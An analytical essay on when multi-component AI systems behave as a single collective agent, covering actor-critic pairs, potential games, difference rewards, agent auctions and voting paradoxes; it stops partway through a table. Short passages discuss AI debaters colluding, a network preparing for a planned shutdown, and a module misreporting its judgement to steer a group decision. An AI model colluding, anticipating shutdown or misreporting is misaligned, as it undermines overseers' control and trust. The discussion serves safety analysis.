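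Suppose that a reward has probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, and that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 with probability 0.6. The critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If someone then changes the world so that action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1, the critic lowers its prediction for action 1 to 0.27, and the actor switches to action 0. Someone who did not know about the critic and assumed that a single agent was maximising reward would have predicted both choices correctly.

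### An incentive that neither part has

The pair also has an incentive to influence the state, but analyzing each part separately does not reveal it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent can affect its utility by influencing that variable. This requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's utility.

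No path runs from the actor's action through the state to its utility. The action affects the state, but the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, which the resulting state does not affect. The critic's predictions affect its own utility directly, but they do not affect the state when the actor's policy is held fixed. On this analysis, neither program has an incentive to influence the state. In the single-agent model, however, the agent does have this incentive, because its action affects the state and the state affects the reward, which is its utility.

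*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed how influence passes between an actor and a critic. The critic's policy responds to changes in how actions lead to states, because it has to predict the resulting rewards. The actor's policy responds to these changes only through the critic's policy. The method analyses each program while holding the other's policy fixed, so when it analyses the actor, these changes can no longer affect the actor through the critic.

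Kenton and colleagues were responding to a problem that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised privately in 2019. Modelling the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its surroundings seemed reasonable, but the standard analysis of that diagram implied that the system was not trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues thought this conclusion was plainly wrong and drew the single-agent diagram to describe the whole system better. Proposition 17 gives the argument that the single-agent diagram is valid.

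The difference could matter in a safety review. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a program that recommends posts to a user, whose designers do not want it to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Suppose the program consists of an actor that chooses the posts and a critic that predicts the clicks. A reviewer who examined them separately could correctly report that neither has an incentive to change the user's opinions, even though the pair would have one if changed opinions led to more clicks.

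Proposition 17 depends on the critic being right about both actions, including the one the actor does not take, but the critic's own utility does not require this. In the original numerical example, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.41 for action 0 but wrongly predicts 0.1 for action 1. The actor takes action 0, so nothing exposes the error. Each program is a best response to the other, but the pair gets an average reward of 0.41 instead of a possible 0.62. The model in the paper excludes this case by giving the critic the correct prediction for each action. A critic that learns from experience would need the actor to try both actions.

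The single-agent model also cannot be used to predict what happens if an operator replaces the critic. A new critic that always gave action 0 the higher prediction would make the actor take action 0, whatever the rewards were. The mapping between the models covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, but the single-agent model has no critic to replace. Predicting how the pair would respond to the replacement of a part therefore requires the detailed model.

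The example also does not show short-sighted parts forming a far-sighted whole, because it has only one step and the pair's goal extends no further into the future than the critic's predictions. In problems with many steps, designers usually have the critic predict the total of later rewards as well. An actor that used only the prediction for its present action could then act on the critic's foresight, much as a myopic program can act on an overseer's. Proposition 17 does not cover that case.

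### When fixed parts cannot form an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a negative result, Proposition 16. Suppose a strong abstraction treats some set of components as one decision-maker. That decision-maker cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- every component in the set has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms in the model
- the translation of the decision-maker's inputs loses no information, so that two different inputs in the detailed model never become the same input in the simple one

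The proof starts with any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, someone could bring about each of them in the detailed model. The components have the same policies in both settings, so they respond to any given input in the same way. The translation never merges different inputs, so the same must be true of the single decision-maker. But a non-trivial agent has to respond differently in at least two settings, so the single decision-maker can't be one.

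If its four programs run fixed code, the restocking system does not qualify as a non-trivial collective agent, because it never changes its ordering rule. With a forecast of 45, it orders 65 cartons when the shelf is empty and 35 when 30 are left, but both orders follow the same rule. If the supplier started delivering only half of every order, the planner would still order 65 cartons for an empty shelf, receive about 32, sell out, and do the same the next day. A shopkeeper who wanted 20 cartons left over would soon start ordering 130.

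This test is stricter than Flint's definition or a high goal-directedness score, because a system can meet both with one policy that suits its present surroundings. To be a non-trivial agent in the sense of Proposition 16, it must change that policy when its surroundings start to work differently.

The condition about information prevents a system from seeming to adapt when it has not. Suppose the simple model records the shelf as "low" both when it is empty and when it holds 30 cartons. If deliveries become less reliable, the shelf will be empty more often, so the average order on "low" evenings will rise from near 35 towards 65. In the simple model, the shop will seem to have changed its policy in response to the supplier, although every program still follows the same rule.

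A component's policy is not fixed if someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by reinforcement generally stops adapting once training ends, so they do not usually count the finished policy as an agent, though they do count the whole training process as one. If the shop's owner retrained the planner every month on the shelf's actual contents, the planner could learn to double its orders, and Proposition 16 would no longer apply.

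### Language models that learn from their context

A language model usually keeps the same weights after its developer releases it. Unless someone retrains it, it can learn that the world has changed only from its context, the text it receives. Proposition 16 might therefore seem to rule out collective agents made of such models.

The argument would treat a model's weights as its policy and its whole context as its input, so every component has a fixed policy. As long as the simple model preserves everything in every context, no group of these components can be a non-trivial agent. But the same reasoning would apply to a single language model, however capable. If a language model did the planner's job, read in a memo that the supplier now delivers half of each order, and doubled its next order, most people would say that it had adapted, but with the diagram drawn this way, it would only have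 responded to a different input.

The modeller could instead draw the diagram with only the day's forecast and stock count as inputs, and define the policy as whatever the language model does with those two numbers after reading the memo. The model would perform the same calculations, but the component's policy would not be fixed, because a change in the supplier's habit would lead to a new memo and so to a new policy.

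MacDermott and colleagues raised a similar objection to Kenton and colleagues' method for identifying agents. In a simple example with a mouse, the method finds an agent only if the diagram includes mechanism variables, even though the diagram without them describes essentially the same causal model. Jørgensen and colleagues also rely on mechanism variables, so their verdict can depend on whether the modeller counts a memo as an input or as part of the policy.

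For systems that run for a long time, there is good reason to count what the models have read as part of their policies. Kenton and colleagues explain a change of mechanism as one that lasts over many rounds, so that a learner can discover it and adjust. A network of language models with a shared memory can adjust in this way without any change to its weights. For example, one model might record on Monday that a delivery was short, and another might read the note on Tuesday and order more. In the post about Mr Jones, MacDermott and colleagues likewise count language models' ability to learn some things from a prompt as a form of adaptation.

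The condition about information is also hard to meet in practice, because a model that preserved every word of every context would not be simple. A useful simple model would summarise the contexts, and Proposition 16 would then give no guarantee.

Fixed weights still support a narrower conclusion. The components' outputs cannot depend on a change if no trace of it reaches any component's context and nobody retrains the components or rewrites their prompts in response. For example, an operator who wants to be confident that a network could not prepare for a planned shutdown would have to check that no message, log or shared file reveals the plan.

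Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could provide assurance about debate, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate can fail if the systems collude, which would make them a collective agent with some aim other than truthful argument. But debaters read each other's arguments, so fixed weights alone would provide little assurance.

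### Countries as agents

For a larger example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility function

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first two terms describe a benefit from the country's own pollution that grows more slowly as pollution rises, and the last describes the harm from the world total. The simulated interventions reduce a for individual citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might.

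In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In the simple model, the five countries are the only players. Each country has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, but with its own values A, B and D. If the countries are collective agents, someone who knows how a tax changes the five countries' preferences should be able to predict the resulting pollution without considering individual citizens.

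Jørgensen and colleagues tried three voting rules. Suppose a country has three citizens whose ideal pollution levels are 2, 3 and 10.

- The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, asks citizens for their full utility functions and uses payments to make honesty their best policy. It then chooses the level with the highest total utility. If all three citizens lose utility equally fast as pollution moves away from their ideal, that level is the average, 5.
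- Median voting chooses the middle of the citizens' preferred levels, 3. Each citizen's utility has a single peak, which prevents the cycles that majority voting can otherwise produce.
- A random dictator is a citizen chosen by lot, whose preferences the country then follows. The result could be 2, 3 or 10.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested the predictions on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would be the same as it was without an intervention. For the random dictator, they averaged that level over many draws. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

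| Voting rule | Error of the five-country model | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Algebra had already shown that the countries are collective agents under VCG. The rule maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and a sum of utilities of this form has the same form, with the citizens' values of A, B and D added up. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation.

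No such formula exists for the median, so the researchers calculated its equilibrium by repeatedly moving each country towards its median vote until the results stopped changing. The five-country model still predicted the outcomes well. A plausible reason is that even if a tax changes which citizen is the median, the new median citizen in a country with at least 99 citizens will usually want almost the same level as the old one.

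The random dictator fails because the outcome depends heavily on who is chosen. The same tax can produce different levels of pollution in different draws, but the five-country model gives only one prediction for that tax. Even the baseline error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules. The random choice of dictator probably also explains why the model did worse than the baseline. The network learned from individual outcomes, so it could learn the effect of an unusual dictator as if it were the effect of a tax.

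In any single draw, each country behaves as a rational agent because it follows its dictator's utility function, but that function changes from one draw to the next. The population was the same in all three experiments, so the difference in results must come from the way each rule combined the citizens' preferences. Similarly, a list of the components' objectives would not be enough for a developer to tell whether a composite system is a collective agent.

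The good result for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. In the five-country model, the equilibrium level for each country is

q = α/2 − δ·Q, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

The network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens and outputs an α for every country. Any set of pollution levels is an equilibrium if α is set to 2(q + δ·Q). An accurate prediction therefore shows that the network can learn how pollution depends on the interventions, but not that the countries are choosing rationally. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the model predicts how the country reacts to changes abroad.

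Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism. The code runs in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. They discuss networks of language models as a possible application but did not test any deployed AI system.

### What the test assumes about rationality

The result can also depend on what counts as rational. The paper's appendix describes two agents with the same utility function, each choosing between 0 and 1. They get 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. For example, two services might each have to choose between an old and a new file format, where the new one works better but only if both use it.

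If each agent makes a best response to the other, there are two equilibria. Both agents may use the new format, or both may use the old one because neither would gain by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both services would always pick the new format. The single-agent model therefore leaves out the old-format equilibrium, so the pair is not a collective agent, even though its members have the same goal.

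Jørgensen and colleagues then replace best response with what they call first-mover rationality, in which each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Each agent now chooses the new format, expecting the other to follow. The single-agent model predicts the same choices, so the pair passes the test.

The framework also assumes that the agents' policies have settled into an equilibrium. Agents that learn at the same time can keep adjusting to one another without settling, and the paper's models are not designed to describe that process. The framework does allow for approximately rational agents if the modeller can say what kind of approximation they use.

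It is hard to know which notion of rationality suits a composite made of language models. Several components may run on the same model, and one that expects its copies to reason as it does might choose the new format without assuming that any of them will follow its lead. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the choice of notion may matter especially for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or can read one another's parameters, and they leave a detailed study to future work.

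## When local objectives add up to one system-wide objective

Components with separate objectives can still push a whole system in one direction. The clearest case is the potential game, which the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. A potential function is one quantity for the whole system that changes by exactly as much as a component's own payoff whenever that component alone changes its choice. Let uᵢ be the payoff of component i, aᵢ its present choice, aᵢ′ another choice open to it, and a₋ᵢ the choices of all the other components. Then Φ is a potential function if

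uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every component, whatever it switches between and whatever the others are doing.

Suppose the components take turns, and each one switches only if this immediately raises its own payoff. Every switch then raises Φ by as much as it raises that component's payoff. The system can never return to a combination of choices it has left, because Φ was lower there. If the number of combinations is finite, the switching has to stop. It stops where no component can gain by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. The components need no memory, forecasts or knowledge of Φ. If the payoffs are costs, Φ falls until the system settles, by the same argument.

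The argument depends on the components moving one at a time. Suppose two services share the left of two identical servers, and each service's delay is proportional to the number of services on its server. Either service could halve its delay by moving alone to the empty right server. If both move at once, they end up sharing the right server instead, and they can keep switching back and forth forever.

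### Two services and two servers

Now suppose the servers differ. Server A gives each user a penalty equal to the number of users on it, and server B gives each user a penalty of 2.1 regardless of how many users it has. Each of two services acts only to reduce its own present penalty.

| Where the services run | Cost to each service | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 and 2 | 3 | 4 |
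| One on each | 1 and 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Both on B | 2.1 and 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

If both services start on B, one of them moves to A, which lowers its cost by 1.1 and the potential from 4.2 to 3.1. The other service's cost is still 2.1 on B but would be 2 on A, so it moves too, and its cost and the potential both fall by 0.1. Neither service will then leave A, because moving back to B would raise its cost by 0.1. But the second move raised the total cost from 3.1 to 4, because it doubled the cost of the service already on A.

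The potential is the sum of the costs that services incur on arrival when they are added one at a time. On server A, the first service incurs a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 2, so the potential is 3. The total cost is higher by 1 because the second arrival also raises the first service's cost by 1. The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that the same calculation works for any number of users and resources, as long as the cost of a resource depends only on how many are using it.

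So the pair minimises a quantity that neither service represents and that its designer would probably not have chosen. An observer can check this by changing the price of B. Both services stay with A until B costs less than 2, which is also when splitting up gives the lower potential. If the pair were minimising total cost, one service would leave A as soon as B cost less than 3, because the total would then be below 4.

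By Flint's definition, the pair is an optimising system, because it ends up with both services on A from every starting point and returns there if someone moves one of them. With only two services, an observer could predict this just as well from the rule that each picks the cheaper server. With hundreds of services, the potential is more useful, because an observer can use it to find where the system can come to rest without following each move.

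Because the potential differs from the total cost, an improvement to the system can also leave everyone worse off. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) gives an example with six drivers and two routes between two towns. Each route has one stretch with a cost of 10x per driver, where x is the number of drivers on it, and another with a cost of 50 + x. With three drivers on each route, each driver's cost is 30 + 53 = 83. A new link road, with a cost of 10 + x, then lets drivers use both 10x stretches and avoid the other two. The first driver to switch lowers their own cost to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 but raises it to 93 for the three drivers on the other route. One of those three then switches too, for a cost of 92. Traffic settles with two drivers on each of the three paths, and every driver's cost is 92, up from 83.

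The two switches lowered Rosenthal's potential from 432 to 430 and then to 429, while the drivers' total travel time rose from 498 to 552. All six drivers would be better off if they all ignored the new road, but none of them can gain by being the only one to ignore it.

### Rewards that line up with the designer's objective

Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert, at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on the reverse problem. They started from a quantity G, the "world utility", that the designer wants to maximise, and asked what reward to give each component so that its selfish choices would increase G.

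Having the components' rewards add up to G is not enough. The two services' costs add up to the total cost, yet the pair still settles on a total of 4. Another plausible condition is that any change that benefits every component must also increase G. The services satisfy this too, and *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* notes that some systems satisfying it quickly evolve to a minimum of G. The condition doesn't prevent this because a component can change its choice without the others benefiting.

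Tumer and Wolpert therefore use a stricter condition. A system is factored if a change by one component alone increases that component's reward exactly when it increases G. The reward and G need not change by the same amount, but otherwise a factored system is a potential game in which the designer has chosen the potential.

The simplest way to achieve this is to give every component G itself as its reward. But in a large system, a component then has great difficulty learning from experience, because its reward goes up and down with everything the others do. The difference reward removes much of this noise:

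Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c).

Here z is what all the components do, and (z₋ᵢ, c) is z with component i's part replaced by a fixed value c. If c means "absent", the reward is what the component adds by being present. Tumer and Wolpert called their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

The subtracted term does not depend on what component i chooses, so it cancels when the component compares two choices:

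Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z).

This equation defines a potential game, with G as the potential. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that subtracting any term that doesn't depend on the component's own move leaves the system factored. The designer can therefore choose the term that makes learning easiest.

With this reward, the two services stop crowding server A. Let G be minus the total cost, so that each service's penalty is the amount its presence adds to the total. When both are on A, the total cost is 4. It would be 1 if either were absent, so each has a penalty of 3, which is its own cost of 2 plus the extra 1 it causes the other. Moving to B would reduce a service's penalty to 3.1 − 1 = 2.1, so one of them moves. The one left on A now has a penalty of 3.1 − 2.1 = 1 and stays. The system settles at a total cost of 3.1 without a manager and without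 either service looking further ahead than before.

Difference rewards can make myopic components serve a shared objective for the present step, but the components still ignore how their actions affect later steps. Tumer and Wolpert describe a router that sends one packet at each step along link A or link B. The cost per packet is x² on A, where x is A's share of the last 1,000 packets, and 1 − x on B. A router that always picks the link with the lower current cost ends up sending about 61.8 per cent of its packets along A, at an average cost of at least 0.380. Sending about 54.8 per cent along A brings the average down to 0.371 or less. The router misses this better split because it ignores that each packet on A slightly raises the cost of later ones. A difference reward can include those later effects if G covers the whole history of the network, but a component that maximises it is then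 no longer myopic.

Tumer and Wolpert compared simulated routers that learned from an approximate difference reward with routers that always chose the lowest-cost path for their own packets. The selfish routers had exact information about current costs, while the learning routers had to estimate them. Even so, the selfish routers' costs per packet were up to 32 per cent higher, and the learning routers almost always avoided Braess' paradox.

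Researchers now use the same idea to train groups of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), two models work on mathematical problems in sequence, and the method compares their joint result with the result when one of them is absent. This often improved their reasoning compared with less specific rewards, although the gains varied between models and datasets. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tests a similar reward for models that each describe one region of a scan. To measure one model's contribution, the system rewrites the final report without that model's description. But the model that combines the descriptions may make up for the missing one, so the difference also depends on how well it does this. This makes the reward a poor measure of how much the absent model contributed.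 By the argument above, it need not point the reward in the wrong direction, since the subtracted score does not depend on what the absent model wrote.

Such rewards can also take a lot of computation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) includes only one method that estimates the effect of individual messages in this way, and the computation it needs grows with the number of messages and the length of the record.

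### An auction for the right to act

Some tasks require steps that bring no reward themselves but make a later reward possible. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) shows how myopic agents could carry out such a task by trading with one another.

Each of their agents can do one thing, such as move right or rotate an image, and decides only how much to bid for the chance to do it. At every step the agents hold an auction. The winner acts, collects any reward from the environment, and then in effect sells the resulting situation to the winner of the next auction. If agent i wins in situation sₜ, its utility is

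Uᵢ = r(sₜ, i) + γ · (highest bid in sₜ₊₁) − (highest bid by any other agent in sₜ),

where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The last term is the price the agent pays. In this kind of auction, named after the economist William Vickrey, the winner pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid exactly what winning is worth to it.

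In an invented example, a reader program and a cleaner program work on a blurred scan of a letter. The reader earns 0.4 for reading the scan as it is and 1 for reading a cleaned-up version, and either reading ends the task. The cleaner can clean the scan but earns no reward for it. There are two copies of each program, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once the scan is clean, both readers bid 1, the reward for reading it. A cleaner that wins the auction for the blurred scan can therefore expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so both cleaners bid 0.9, while the readers bid only 0.4. A cleaner wins, and then a reader earns the full reward of 1. If each step had gone to the program with the highest immediate reward, a reader would have read the blurred scan for a reward of 0.4.

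The cleaner needs no information about why anyone would want a clean scan, because the price reflects what cleaning is worth. The price guides the cleaner much as the critic's predictions guided the actor in the actor-critic system. The cleaner's objective includes the sale of its own work but not its profits from any later auctions.

Chang and colleagues define an agent's optimal societal Q-value as the total discounted reward the whole society can expect if that agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. They prove that if every agent bids this value and the highest bidder acts, the society follows the best possible policy. They also prove that if each agent's value for winning is fixed in advance at its optimal societal Q-value, each agent does best to bid that value whatever the others do.

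In the market, the value of winning depends on later bids, so the guarantee is weaker. Bidding the optimal value is a Nash equilibrium. In tasks with a fixed maximum length, it is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Under the main theorem, Theorem 5.5, the winner also pays exactly what it bid if every agent has at least one copy with the same ability. The copies matter because an agent without a close competitor could bid far too much and still pay little. Its inflated bid would overpay the previous winner and create what Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

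None of this proves that agents that have to learn their bids will reach the good equilibrium, because there are also bad ones. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The copies are meant to make this less likely by adding competition, and the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

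In one experiment, the agents had to move right through a row of states to reach a reward of 0.8 at the end. The societies without copies failed to find the best policy. The society that learned fastest had copies and a payment rule under which each winner received exactly what the next winner paid. In another experiment, agents learned to compose rotations and shifts of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could recognise them, and they scored an average of 0.933 out of 1. Both tasks are small, and Chang and colleagues call the learning dynamics of such societies an open problem.

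Even so, the theorem shows more firmly than the potential game does that myopic parts can form a far-sighted whole. At the equilibrium it describes, the society makes the same sequence of decisions as a single agent maximising long-term reward would. Each member considers only its present auction, but the auction prices reflect future rewards.

### Watson's comparison of wholes and parts

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) offers a way to decide whether a composite has agency beyond that of its components. On this account, a system becomes more of an agent when the relationships among its parts help them do better at what they were already trying to do. This typically requires giving up a short-term gain for a larger one later. A ball rolling downhill shows no agency in this sense, because it stops in the first hollow even if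 there is a deeper one beyond the next rise. A system that could direct its climb toward the deeper hollow would show some agency.

We need only state each component's objective and compare how well each component meets its own under different arrangements, without deciding what the whole system ought to achieve.

Each service tries to reduce its cost, and left to themselves, both settle on server A, at a cost of 2 each. The pair moves down the potential and stops, much as the ball rolls downhill and stops. The potential describes this behaviour well, but it does not give the pair any agency beyond that of its members.

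The two services could do better by taking turns on B. Each would have a loss of 2.1 in one round and 1 in the next, an average of 1.55. The service on B gives up 0.1 in that round and saves 1 in the next. If the services came to coordinate like this, the pair would pass Watson's test.

The difference reward also reduces the total to 3.1, but in that case the designer supplied the arrangement. Watson suggests we might want to reserve the word "agent" for systems whose parts can acquire such relationships themselves. Without turn-taking, one service would also be worse off by its original standard, at 2.1 instead of 2, so the total would improve but not every part would benefit.

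Watson describes one way parts might acquire useful relationships without a designer. A network of simple units repeatedly settles into a stable state and is then scrambled by a shock. Each time it settles, the connections between units that agree become slightly stronger. In many such networks, better stable states can be reached from more starting points, so the network visits them more often and reinforces them more. Eventually, the network can escape states where it would once have got stuck. In a related model, selfish agents changed how much attention they gave one another, which sometimes caused total utility to fall temporarily and then rise above its earlier level. *Can Government Be Self-Organized?*, which applies the mechanism to a model of the ancient Mexican city of Teotihuacan, reports that the network often reached the best possible state without having visited it before.

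This would not help the two services, which both settle on A however often someone scrambles them. Repetition could only strengthen the habit that keeps their costs high. The mechanism needs a system with several stable states, where the better states are easier to reach, and a designer cannot assume that a network of AI services will meet these conditions.

Biologists disagree about how much such descriptions explain. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, accept that goal-based explanations can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. *Biological agency* argues that it is theoretically unsound to claim that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain organisms' agency. Watson's comparison does not depend on that claim, since he assumes that a full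 mechanical account of the system may be available. He considers only whether the parts do better in one arrangement than in another, which anyone can measure in a composite AI system once they have specified the parts' objectives.

### Settling is not planning

A system that settles at an optimum of its potential pursues that optimum reactively, so it does not prepare for disturbances. Suppose the operator announces that server A will close at midnight. Both services will stay on A until then, because A costs 2 and B costs 2.1, and the announcement changes neither price. If moving takes an hour, both services will be unavailable for that hour.

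The optimum may also be only a local one. In the earlier example of two services choosing between an old and a new file format, their payoffs are always equal, so that shared payoff is itself a potential function. The potential is 1 when both use the old format and 2 when both use the new one. If both start with the old format, neither will switch, because the potential would fall to 0 until the other followed.

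Difference rewards do not solve this, because the services' interests already agree. They change which quantity the components increase, but the components still stop wherever no single change would increase it further. A planner could move the pair to the new format by switching both services together, and a service that expected the other to follow could do it by switching first. Random disturbances might also work, but if one leaves the services on different formats, the outcome depends on which service moves next, and they are as likely to return to the old format as to adopt the new one.

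The auction can get past some obstacles of this kind, because an agent can earn money from a step that brings no reward until later. But this foresight depends on bids the agents have learned from experience. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward from one goal to another, the society needed further training to adjust its bids, although it adjusted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. If the agents had never met a server closure, their bids would not reflect an announcement of one. If closures had regularly followed announcements during training, the agents could learn that a service already moved to B sells for more after an announcement. The society would then prepare for the closure, even though each agent was only trying to profit from its current sale.

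## When no single goal describes the system

Components with conflicting objectives can fail to form a single agent even if each is perfectly rational. Depending on how the objectives conflict, the system may never settle, may choose differently when the order of its options changes, or may contradict itself.

### An endless chase

Suppose a company has two data centres, North and South, and stores a database and its backup in either one. One program chooses where to put the database. It scores 1 if the backup is in the other centre, so that a fire cannot destroy both, and 0 otherwise. Another program chooses where to put the backup. It scores 1 if the database is in the same centre, where copying is fastest, and 0 otherwise.

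The database and its backup both start in North. The first program moves the database to South, and the second moves the backup after it. The first program then moves the database back to North, and the second returns the backup there too. Each move raises the score of the program that made it from 0 to 1, and nothing prevents the cycle from repeating.

A potential function would have to rise by 1 at each of these four steps, so it would be 4 higher at the end than at the start. But the arrangement is the same at both points, so no such function exists. More generally, Monderer and Shapley showed that a potential function exists exactly when the movers' payoff changes add up to zero around every cycle in which two components switch in turn and then switch back in turn. The two services on servers A and B meet this condition. If both start on B, the changes in the movers' costs are −1.1, −0.1,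 0.1 and 1.1, which add up to zero.

Allowing both programs to move at once would not help, because in any arrangement only one of them can gain by moving. The total score cannot serve as a common goal either, since it is 1 in every arrangement. One program moves the database away whenever the backup arrives, and the other keeps bringing the backup back to it. An operator who watched only the database might conclude that the system was avoiding being copied, but that describes only the first program's behaviour.

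### Three evaluators and three plans

An orchestrator asks three evaluators to rank plans X, Y and Z. The first ranks them XYZ, the second YZX and the third ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox.

If the orchestrator compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the order of comparison decides the result. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so the plan left out of the first comparison always wins. For example, if the orchestrator compares X and Y first, X wins but then loses to Z. A component that only lists the plans alphabetically can therefore determine the output.

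With a fixed order, the output is the same every time, so repeated runs would not reveal the problem, but removing a losing plan would. If the orchestrator starts with X and Y, the system chooses Z. Without X, it chooses Y over Z. A system that chose by a single ranking would still choose Z after a plan it had rejected was removed.

A cycle can also waste resources, as the AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Suppose the system is carrying out plan X and will pay one credit for any change that a majority of evaluators prefers. It will spend three credits switching to Z, then to Y, then back to X.

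Of the 216 possible combinations of the evaluators' rankings, 12 produce a cycle, so random rankings would produce one about 6 per cent of the time. Cycles can't occur when preferences have a single peak along a scale, as they do in the voting simulation, because the middle one of three plans is then nobody's last choice. The evaluators' rankings don't meet that condition, since every plan is somebody's last choice.

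### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting on facts can go wrong as well. Suppose three modules decide whether to install a software patch. They judge whether the patch fixes the fault (p), whether it is safe (q), and whether both are true (p and q). If both are true, the system should install the patch.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First module | true | true | true |
| Second module | true | false | false |
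| Third module | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each module is consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a legal example. An appellant should get a retrial if the court used inadmissible evidence or if the confession was forced. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. If they vote on the retrial, the appellant gets it by two votes to one. If they vote on each ground separately, each fails by two votes to one, so there is no retrial.

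The problem also affects numerical estimates. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians do not. The median output per worker (€106,000) times the median number of workers (26 million) is €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians also gives inconsistent figures.

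Dietrich and List prove that no voting rule can avoid the problem without giving something up. When three or more issues constrain one another in this way, no rule can meet all six of these conditions:

- it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements
- its collective judgements are always consistent
- it treats all members equally
- when the group splits between two sets of judgements, it favours neither set in advance
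- it decides each issue using only the members' judgements on that issue
- its result stays the same if another member comes to agree with it

They consider the first four hard to drop. One way to give up the fifth is to let the modules vote only on p and q, and then to derive the conclusion from the results. The system would then install the patch, although two of its three modules judged that it should not.

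*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* summarises the general conclusion that Christian List and Pettit drew from such cases. A group facing the dilemma has to act as an agent would and keep its own judgements rational, even if it endorses things its members do not. A group agent therefore needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority of its members.

List has since extended the comparison to AI systems, which, like companies, are non-human agents with goals that can affect society. He tentatively argues that both might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. Dietrich and List also mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as an example of their aggregation problem.

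A procedure that restores consistency can let a module manipulate the result. In the patch example, the second module accepts p but rates the patch unsafe. If it misreports p as false, the majority on p changes and the system does not install the patch, which matches the module's own judgment about what to do. A module scored on the accuracy of each answer has no incentive to misreport, but one scored on whether the final decision matches its own judgment does. An observer who treated the group as a single agent would think it had changed its mind about whether the patch works.

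Larger groups may be more consistent. Dietrich and List prove that as a group grows, its median judgements become almost certain to be true, and therefore consistent, if the members judge independently, are equally reliable and are competent on every issue. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. Components that run on the same language model are especially unlikely to judge independently, because they may share its mistakes.

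### Two buyers that do not add up to one

Suppose two services, a renderer and an archiver, each have 12 credits a day to spend on processor hours and storage. The renderer buys six processor hours first and spends the rest on storage. The archiver buys six units of storage first and spends the rest on processor hours. Each service's purchases fit a simple utility function.

| Prices | Renderer | Archiver | Together |
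|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: processor hour 2, storage 1 | 6 hours, 0 storage | 3 hours, 6 storage | 9 hours, 6 storage |
| Tuesday: processor hour 1, storage 2 | 6 hours, 3 storage | 0 hours, 6 storage | 6 hours, 9 storage |

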